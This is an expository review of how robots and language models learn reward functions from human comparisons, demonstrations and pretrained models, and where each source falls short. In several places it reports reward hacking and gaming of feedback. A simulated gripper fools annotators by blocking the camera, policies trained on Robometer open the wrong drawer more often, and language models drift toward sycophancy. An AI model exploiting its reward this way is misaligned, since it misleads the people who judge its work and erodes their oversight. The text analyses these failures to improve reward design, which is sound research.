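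Unlike a clip comparison, a sketch also records when something went well or badly. Suppose the arm knocks over the red block in the last half second of a clip, and the person prefers the other clip. The formula contains only each clip's total reward, so training pushes down the reward equally at all 20 timesteps, including the harmless ones before the collision. The model must be trained on many other clips in which those harmless moments lead to something good before it can learn which part was at fault.

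### What people may be judging

The formula assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this with two clips of a car. In the first, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it, so it has lost no reward yet. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash but scrapes the wall, so it loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher total, but most people would surely prefer the second.

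Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When the results of actions are predictable and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where R is the total reward during the clip, and V is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from a given state.

For example, a delivery van might lose 1 for every step until it arrives. When it is five steps from its destination, V is −5. If it takes two steps in the right direction, it loses 2 and V becomes −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it also loses 2, but V becomes −7 and the regret is 4. Both clips have a total of −2, so a model based on totals predicts that people will choose between them at random, while a model based on regret predicts that they will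 prefer the clip in which the van goes the right way.

The same reasoning applies when the arm has gripped the plug at a bad angle. Letting go has zero regret if it is the best available move, even though it looks like a loss of progress.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better. They recruited participants online and taught them to steer a van around a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each ordinary step cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the team removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

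| Model of people's choices | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

(The last column converts the loss back into a probability.) Regret does better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. More direct evidence that people look beyond the total comes from pairs whose totals differed by the same amount. In those pairs, people tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position than before.

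With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did, but with 181 or more, both models always led to it.

For a real robot, regret has two drawbacks. The annotator has to recognise the best available move, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the task well. The engineers also have to estimate V for each reward function they consider, which is manageable on a ten-by-ten grid but much harder for a robot arm with cameras.

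People's answers may also depend on how the question is asked. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which encourages them to judge the total. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either by outcomes or by the quality of decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, asks what happens if people judge by regret but engineers fit a model based on totals. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls the quantity that such a model learns the optimal advantage, which is minus the regret of each step. With predictable results and no discounting, it equals

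r + V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the true reward plus a change in potential, with V as the potential. Adding a change in potential leaves the best policies unchanged, so in principle the mistake is harmless and even gives the robot useful guidance.

But under any model based on totals, people's choices between equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every timestep, because the constant raises both totals by the same amount. This doesn't matter if every episode has the same length, but it can reverse the task if the episode ends on success. As Knox and colleagues point out, a van that earns 1 per step instead of losing 1 will avoid its destination. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments because when an episode ends can give away information about the task. Removing them also avoids the problem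 with constants.

### Rewards that depend on earlier moments

The models so far score each timestep by the current state and action. A person who watches a clip remembers how it began, and one striking moment may decide their choice. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore replace the plain total with a weighted one:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each reward r_t depends on everything in the clip up to that timestep, and each weight w_t depends on the whole clip. If the arm knocks over the red block near the end, the network can put most of the weight on the collision, which helps identify when the mistake happened.

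They trained this model and two others on the same human answers, and used the resulting rewards to train simulated robots from existing recordings. The table shows averages over four datasets of each kind, with 8 runs per dataset. Higher is better, and the manipulation figures are percentage success rates.

| Reward | Mazes | Running and hopping | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
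| Learned, current state and action only | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Learned, simpler network with memory | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Learned, Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The improvement is large in the mazes, but in manipulation it is less than two points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in running and hopping comes from one dataset, where the model without memory averaged 11.6 and varied widely from run to run. On the other three datasets, the averages are 79 and 83. So a history-dependent reward can help a lot, but these results don't establish that people's judgments of ordinary arm movements depend much on history.

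A memory of the clip also can't include anything from before the clip began. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* by learning from complete attempts. In one of their simulated tasks, entering a treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already collected a key. The agent's state contains only its position, not whether it has the key. In another task, the reward depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone.

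Their network infers the reward at every timestep from the total score of each attempt. It carries a small memory from one timestep to the next and passes it to the policy, which can then choose whether to look for the key or head for the treasure. Early and colleagues report that agents trained this way did as well as agents that could see the true hidden information, and sometimes better.

The task of salting a soup exactly once has the same structure. However, a program supplied the scores in these experiments, and a score for each attempt gives more information than a choice between two attempts. Whether human comparisons would be enough to learn such a memory remains to be tested.

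### Choosing how a robot walks

Legged robots are a good test of whether comparisons can specify how a robot moves, since a robot can cover the same ground at the same speed with quite different steps. In recent work, language models often make the comparisons. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues describe the desired gait in words to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which then compares pairs of recordings given as lists of numbers, such as body height, velocity and which feet are touching the ground. A network learns a reward from the model's answers, and the robot trains on the sum of this reward and a conventional hand-written one.

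In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to move at 1.5 metres a second with either quick or slow steps. The table compares its steps per second with those produced by two alternative methods. In one of these, Eureka, a language model writes the reward function as code.

| Source of the reward | Quick steps requested | Slow steps requested |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward plus comparisons (LAPP) | 4.54 | 1.67 |
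| Code from a language model (Eureka) | 3.06 | 2.38 |
| Hand-written reward only | 2.78 | 2.78 |

Jian and colleagues also obtained a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two back feet. To control the stepping rate, the reward model needed the last eight timesteps as input. When they replaced this model with a simpler network that received only one timestep, they could control neither the rate nor the gait. This fits the earlier argument about frames, because foot contact at one instant doesn't show how often the feet come down.

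The robot also learned a full backflip in simulation. Without the comparisons, at its best it turned only 49 degrees on average. To make learning easier, all the robots in this test first learned to jump, started some attempts in mid-air, and weighed less during training than in the final test.

Because the hand-written reward already trained the robot to walk, these comparisons mainly determined how it walked. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used no hand-written reward in *MAPL*. For each pair of recordings, they asked GPT-5-mini separately which robot kept closer to the requested velocity, which was more stable, and which moved more smoothly. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, their simulated robots did about as well as, or better than, robots trained on an expert's ten-term reward.

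Separate questions are easier to answer, but the answers can't show how much smoothness is worth giving up for speed. The researchers chose the weights themselves, using 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness (0.25 on stairs and obstacles). An overall choice between two clips does include a judgment about that trade-off, though perhaps an unreliable one.

Their robots learned to walk even though they were rewarded for the change in score between timesteps, and these changes cancel out over a stride. The score depends on velocity, so a robot walking at the right speed can keep its score high throughout the stride. The change in score, computed without the discount factor γ, acts like a small reward for a high score.

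These studies show that comparisons of behaviour can specify a gait, but they don't show that people could make those comparisons. A language model given foot contacts as numbers can count the steps exactly, but a person watching a video of 4.5 steps a second would probably notice only that the steps were quick.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues asked people to walk in a powered exoskeleton with different gaits and say which they preferred. A program used their answers to adjust the gait to each wearer. The wearers were the best judges because they were comparing comfort, among other things, and a video would not have shown it.

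### Clips from different stages of a task

A stride has no obvious beginning or end, but most manipulation tasks have stages. Suppose one clip shows the gripper reaching smoothly for the green block, and the other shows it shakily lowering that block onto the red one. Should people prefer the smoother clip or the one from the later stage?

In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested this with recordings of a skilled simulated arm opening a window. They cut the recordings into clips of 20 timesteps and asked people which clip was more beneficial for achieving the goal. People clearly preferred clips from later in the task. In effect, they were judging which moment was closer to success, so their answers contained little information about how well the arm had moved.

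This result is also evidence that regret does not fully explain people's choices. All the clips came from a skilled policy, so they should have had little regret, and people choosing by regret should have been close to indifferent between them. The wording of the question may have encouraged people to favour the later clips.

Comparisons across stages can use up a lot of human effort. Luan and colleagues analyse a simplified task with 100 stages and five actions in each. The 500 combinations of stage and action form 124,750 pairs, but only 1,000 of these (0.8%) involve the same stage. If people always prefer the later stage, the other 99.2% don't help the robot choose between actions. In the worst case, the number of extra comparisons grows with the square of the number of stages.

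Luan and colleagues address this by showing people pairs from similar stages of a task. Nobody has to mark the stages, because a network learns to estimate how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another. If this is easy, the two states are treated as likely to be in the same stage. They report that robots trained this way learned tasks with several stages faster and more successfully than those trained with earlier methods.

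Dropping the other comparisons entirely would be a mistake. In the simplified task, every action leads to the next stage, so the robot can't get stuck. But a real arm could learn to reach well for the green block, over and over, if nothing in its reward favoured picking the block up. Its reward needs to measure progress through the stages as well as how well the arm carries out each one.

### Progress within an attempt, comparisons between attempts

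In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train one reward model on both progress and comparisons. (They are a different team from the Liang and colleagues who built *RRM-Bench-1K*.) From successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict how much of the video has passed at each frame. It also learns to predict which of two videos shows an instruction being carried out better.

The comparisons are useful because it is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, but easy to say that it was worse than a success. A program ranks the pairs, so no one has to watch them. It ranks a success above a failure, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs in reverse. This let the team use more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

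On average, Robometer's rankings of attempts agreed with the true rankings 14% better than those of earlier reward models, and Robometer was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poorer ones. Robots using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative in several uses, including reinforcement learning and choosing which recordings to imitate. The team ran these tests itself, and the gains come from the whole system, including its large dataset.

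These comparisons mostly concern whether the robot did the task, a narrower question than the one people answer about clips. The model receives eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so that it can't use duration as a sign of quality. This is sensible when failures tend to run longer, but it can hide the difference between a careful carry and a hasty one, as with *RynnValue*. To teach the model that difference, someone would have to compare successful attempts with each other and include the timing in the model's input.

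### What clips can and cannot settle

For tasks that were hard to specify by comparing timesteps, it helps to separate whether a person can see what matters in a two-second clip from whether the reward model has the information it needs to learn from the person's answer.

| Task | Can a person judge it from two seconds? | What the reward model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a full cup slowly | Yes | Velocity, or several recent frames |
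| Walk on a treadmill | Yes | Velocity, or several recent frames |
| Keep coffee away from a laptop | Yes, if the clip shows the mug passing it | The current image |
| Move a scanner at exactly 10 cm/s | Only roughly | Velocity |
| Shake a bottle three times | Only if all three shakes fit in the clip | A count |
| Salt the soup once | No, if the salting came earlier | A record of the salting |
| Put the opener in the drawer and close it | Only if the clip shows the opener going in | A record of where it went |
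| Press lightly on a glass | No | A force sensor |

The first three rows show the clearest gains. In the coffee task, people no longer have to call a mug halfway across the desk "closer to success". The reward model can also give a large penalty for passing over the laptop, because its scores don't have to stay between 0 and 1. The penalty still has to outweigh the time the arm saves by taking the direct route, so some comparisons should show that trade-off.

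For the scanner, people can see speed in a clip but can't measure it, and even the *ICPL* volunteers, who watched complete videos, sometimes misjudged which robot was faster.

Longer clips would help with the bottle, the soup and the drawer, and a complete episode would show everything the camera recorded. But people would take longer to give each answer, and it would be even harder to tell which moment decided the answer. The robot's reward model and policy would also still need memory, however much the annotator had seen.

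Changing the clip length doesn't reveal facts that the camera misses. The gripper that only appeared to be holding an object fooled people who were comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large joint torques that their simulated tasks normally include, because a person watching can't see torque.

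## What the limits mean for specifying rewards from human feedback

In many of these tasks, the question people answer leaves out something they want from the robot. This is an instance of a general argument about learning rewards from human feedback:

1. People's answers reveal their preferences only about things that differ between the options.
2. Training leaves the policy free in whatever the reward leaves out.
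3. Whoever chooses the form of the question therefore assumes that everything that matters to the goal will differ between the options.

Anyone who asks which frame is closer to success assumes that good and bad attempts contain different frames. This is true for ordinary blocks but not for the fragile one. The first two premises need some qualification, though.

### What an answer can rule out

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the movements the person could have made. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have left it running. If option c has reward r(c), the probability that the person chooses it is

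e^(βr(c)) / (the sum of e^(βr) over all the options)

where β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

One of their examples is a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal, but only one crosses the rug. Suppose reaching the goal is worth g and crossing the rug costs k. The probability that the person chooses the path around the rug is

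e^(βg) / (e^(βg) + e^(β(g − k))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βk))

The g cancels, so the answer contains information about the rug but none about the goal.

The same thing happens with the fragile block. Suppose we think an annotator is equally likely to want a gentle landing or not to care. Either way, they would rank a moment with green held above red higher than one with green on the floor of the basket, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 even after ten thousand such answers. Now suppose we show them pairs of clips, each with a slow descent and a fast one. Someone who wants a gentle landing picks the slow one 80% of the time, and someone who doesn't care picks it 50% of the time. If the annotator picks the slow clip in eight out of ten pairs, the odds that they want a gentle landing rise to about 7 to 1. After 32 out of 40, they are over 2,000 to 1.

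People's comparisons can only show a preference for how a robot moves if the options differ in movement, but that difference may not be enough. Luan and colleagues' window-opening clips differed in how well the arm moved, but people mostly judged how far the task had progressed.

### What unlimited answers would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves how much each kind of feedback, even in unlimited amounts, would leave undetermined about the reward. The table gives simplified versions of some of the results.

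| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always takes a best action | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by someone who makes costly mistakes less often | A change in potential, and how the reward is split among an action's possible results |
| Comparisons of pieces of behaviour of any length, with more mistakes on close calls | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
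| Comparisons of the same pieces without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments their spacing too |

People who make mistakes provide more information than people who don't, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how strong a preference is. If people choose one clip 95% of the time and another only 73%, the first has the larger advantage. Without mistakes, both figures would be 100%. This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't hold for many other kinds of mistake.

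They also show that the information missing from feedback often does not harm the resulting behaviour. Most of the feedback sources they study are enough to find a best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Comparisons without mistakes are an exception, because they reveal only an order, which isn't enough when actions have uncertain results.

However, the theorem assumes that people's answers reflect the total reward they want the robot to maximise. When annotators say which frame is closer to success, their wish for a gentle landing doesn't affect their answers, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

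A harmless gap can also become harmful when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose that carrying a cup quickly spills the water half the time, and that demonstrations reveal only the average reward for a fast carry, which is 0. That average fits a reward of 1 for a dry carry and −1 for a spill, but it also fits the reverse. With a deeper cup that spills 10% of the time, the first reward gives a fast carry an average of 0.8, and the second gives it −0.8. A robot trained on the second would prefer spilling. People who compare clips can see the spill, so their answers would rule out the second reward.

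Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Later work partly solves this. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward will transfer if the feedback comes from environments that differ enough in how they respond to actions, even if the reward isn't fully determined. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its own guarantee to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal. That guarantee doesn't cover demonstrators who always take the best action, because only variation in their choices shows how much they prefer one action to another.

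### Using demonstrations to fill the gap

One reply to the argument is that engineers rarely rely on a single kind of human feedback. An operator who demonstrates the task by lowering the fragile block slowly has chosen that movement over all faster ones, which is evidence that slowness matters. In the rug example, a demonstration rules out more possible rewards than a comparison does.

But nobody sees the options a demonstrator considered. The demonstrator may have moved slowly only because the remote control was awkward. If the learning algorithm assumes every speed was equally easy, it will wrongly infer a preference for slowness. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can make the inferred reward worse.

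The operator's care also has to affect the training objective. Cabi and colleagues trained their policies without an extra term for copying the operator, so a careful demonstration couldn't make a slow descent worth more than a fast one.

Mixing kinds of feedback works better if each supplies what the other lacks. In tests with simulated choices, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that such mixtures are sensitive to assumptions about how people behave. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns one reward from several kinds of feedback, tests this sensitivity, for example by modelling a very unreliable labeller as nearly perfect.

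### Relying on what a model already knows

Another reply is that a large pretrained model has already learned that robots shouldn't spill things or knock them over, so nobody has to be asked about it. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested this with three reward models. ReWiND learned from successful demonstrations and distorted copies of them. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames. The third was the progress model from *Robo-Dopamine*. People had scored recordings of real robots from 0 to 100, and the team counted how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the person had.

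The models matched people's choices on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. Each model's score for an attempt was the sum of its scores throughout that attempt, so if attempts differed in length, a longer one may have scored higher just because it lasted longer. That could account for some of the disagreement.

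It wouldn't account for the individual cases. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate. GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores during the spill.

Tian and colleagues doubt that missing force and touch sensors are to blame, since people could judge these attempts without such readings. They think the models have seen too few failures, and they tested this by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit for a new task may be smaller.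 Still, the model evidently didn't use information about failure in its scoring until the prompt included examples of how failure should affect the score.

### Relying on the robot's default behaviour

The remaining reply is that a robot that already behaves sensibly will continue to do so in matters that the reward leaves open. There is something to this. Engineers often penalise a policy for departing from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by

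e^(r/λ)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the total reward for the behaviour, and λ (lambda) is larger when the penalty is stronger.

Suppose the arm starts by carrying the full cup slowly 90% of the time and quickly 10% of the time. If the reward is the same for both, training doesn't change these proportions. So the policy can vary in ways the reward doesn't measure, but training won't necessarily make it do so. Rewards based on progress, however, usually depend on speed. If the total reward for a fast carry is 3λ higher than for a slow one, training reduces the share of slow carries from 90% to about 31%.

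*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated arm trained to open the middle one of several drawers. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and the upper drawer in 14%. Training it on scores from Robometer, which was kept fixed throughout, raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is well within the margin of error.

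The formula explains why both outcomes became more common. The prediction in the table uses λ = 0.5 and assigns each attempt the average score for its kind.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

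The value of λ determines how large the changes are and was chosen to match the results, which partly explains the close fit. Robometer scores opening the right drawer slightly higher than opening the wrong one. But most failures make hardly any progress and score far lower than either, so training replaces them with anything that looks like progress, including opening the wrong drawer.

The usual checks would miss this, because task success was rising and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but wrong-drawer failures were too small a share of all failures to lower the overall figure much.

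The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on task completion. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer rates between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube, with a slightly different red cube beside it as a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, so before training, Luo and colleagues predicted trouble when the decoy was there. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in that position, and fell from 18% to 0% with the cubes swapped.

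The prediction method can also be used as a check before training. Someone runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, and sees whether attempts with the wrong object score higher than the attempts they could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The predictions were right in all nine studies, although two of them were made after training.

Repairing the reward required no new labels. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position and produced new images for Robometer to score. In these images, a wrong stack looked the same as no stack. In the arrangement that had caused trouble, the robot stopped building wrong stacks and success rose from 19% to 82%. This only works when training in a simulator, because nobody can undo a real arm's actions so neatly. Withholding the reward whenever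 another object moved was not a good substitute, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

### Three failures and their remedies

Prior knowledge and default behaviour therefore fill some of the gaps, but not reliably. A bad reward can have any of three causes, and knowing which one helps in deciding what to do about it.

| What has gone wrong | Example | Effect of more answers of the same kind | Remedy |
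|---|---|---|---|
| The person answers wrongly | An annotator misses that the plug is tilted and prefers the frame where the arm holds it | Cancels out independent mistakes, but not shared ones | A better view, more practice or a second opinion |
| The reward can't represent the right answer | The model receives the same image of a closed drawer whether or not the opener is inside | A more exact compromise between contradictory labels | A memory, a sensor or a different form of reward |
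| The question leaves out what matters | Annotators rank frames of the fragile block by position | None | A new question, or a written rule |

Engineers can detect the first failure by checking whether people change their answers after seeing a better view. They can test for the second by giving a person exactly what the reward model receives. If people agree after watching the video but can't decide from the model's input, collecting more labels won't help.

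The third is the hardest to notice because people agree with one another and the reward model predicts their answers well. To notice it, somebody has to watch the trained robot and be free to object to anything it does. The evaluators in the recordings that Tian and colleagues used could do this, since they explained in writing why they preferred one attempt to another. Their reasons included unstable grasps, dangerous contact and shortcuts, which a question about progress would not reveal.

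Fixing one failure can expose another, as when people compare clips but the reward model still receives single images.

Reward delusions are a different problem, because new labels help with them if those labels cover new situations. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that many reward models can fit the same correct labels and that some of them will perform poorly in other situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly notes that current methods often learn features that merely correlate with what people approve of.

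The drawer experiment shows how hard it can be to diagnose a failure. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction means. They recommend training it on failures in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object. That would fix the problem if its training comparisons seldom varied the object. But vision-language models are also known to have trouble with spatial descriptions such as "upper" and "middle". If that is the main cause, the model may need a better way of identifying objects as well as more examples.

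Even a single comparison can leave out how much better one option is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, people always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its benefits. By their own estimates B is worth 4 on average, but they choose A 60% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but it wouldn't show how much better B is when people do recognise its value.

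### Whole answers and single steps in language models

People who train language models similarly choose between judging a complete answer and judging each step of the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model makes two sign errors that cancel, so its final answer to an equation is correct. An automatic check of that answer gives it full marks, while a judge who looks at each step would catch both errors. But every step can also be correct without bringing the solution any closer, just as a robot arm can keep reaching skilfully for a block and never pick it up.

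Text has some advantages over video. The earlier steps stay on the page, so someone judging the tenth step can check the first nine. As Tian and colleagues point out, people can also judge a language model's output directly, and producing more of it takes only computing power. A robot has to carry out its actions on real hardware before anyone can judge the result, so it is easier to try a different form of question with a language model.

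Making feedback easier to collect doesn't prevent the effect seen with the drawers. Luo and colleagues use the same condition that Shapira and colleagues (2026) identified for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. If agreeable answers score above average, training makes them more common, even if an honest and correct answer scores higher.

### Better questions, or goals beyond any quick judgment

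Cabi and colleagues treat the problems with speed and walking as limits of their interface and call for better interfaces to cover more tasks. Much of the evidence supports them. By comparing clips, annotators can express a preference that a robot carry an object slowly or walk with a particular gait, and a rule or a sensor can handle some of the other cases. Casper and colleagues also think the problem is tractable when annotators can't see everything that matters, since engineers can show them more.

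Other difficulties would remain with any interface. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. They also argue that richer feedback inevitably costs more to collect, so a question that captures everything may be too expensive to ask often enough.

A robot could face the same problem when it screws a shelf to a wall that has to hold books for ten years. Neither a short clip nor a video of the whole job shows whether the screws have gripped the wall. Annotators could prefer screws that are straight and flush, which is probably a good sign in work by a skilled person. But a robot trained on those answers might learn to make screws look flush without gripping, just as the simulated robot learned to put its gripper in front of the camera. Hanging a weight on the shelf would be a much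 better test, though it takes longer and might pull the shelf down.

Whether a quick judgment is good enough depends partly on how engineers use it. Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be. If engineers only want to choose the best of ten recorded attempts at hanging a shelf, straight screws may be a reasonable guide to which shelf is most secure. If they train a robot for thousands of attempts to maximise a score based on straight screws, they need to test some of the shelves by hanging weights on them.
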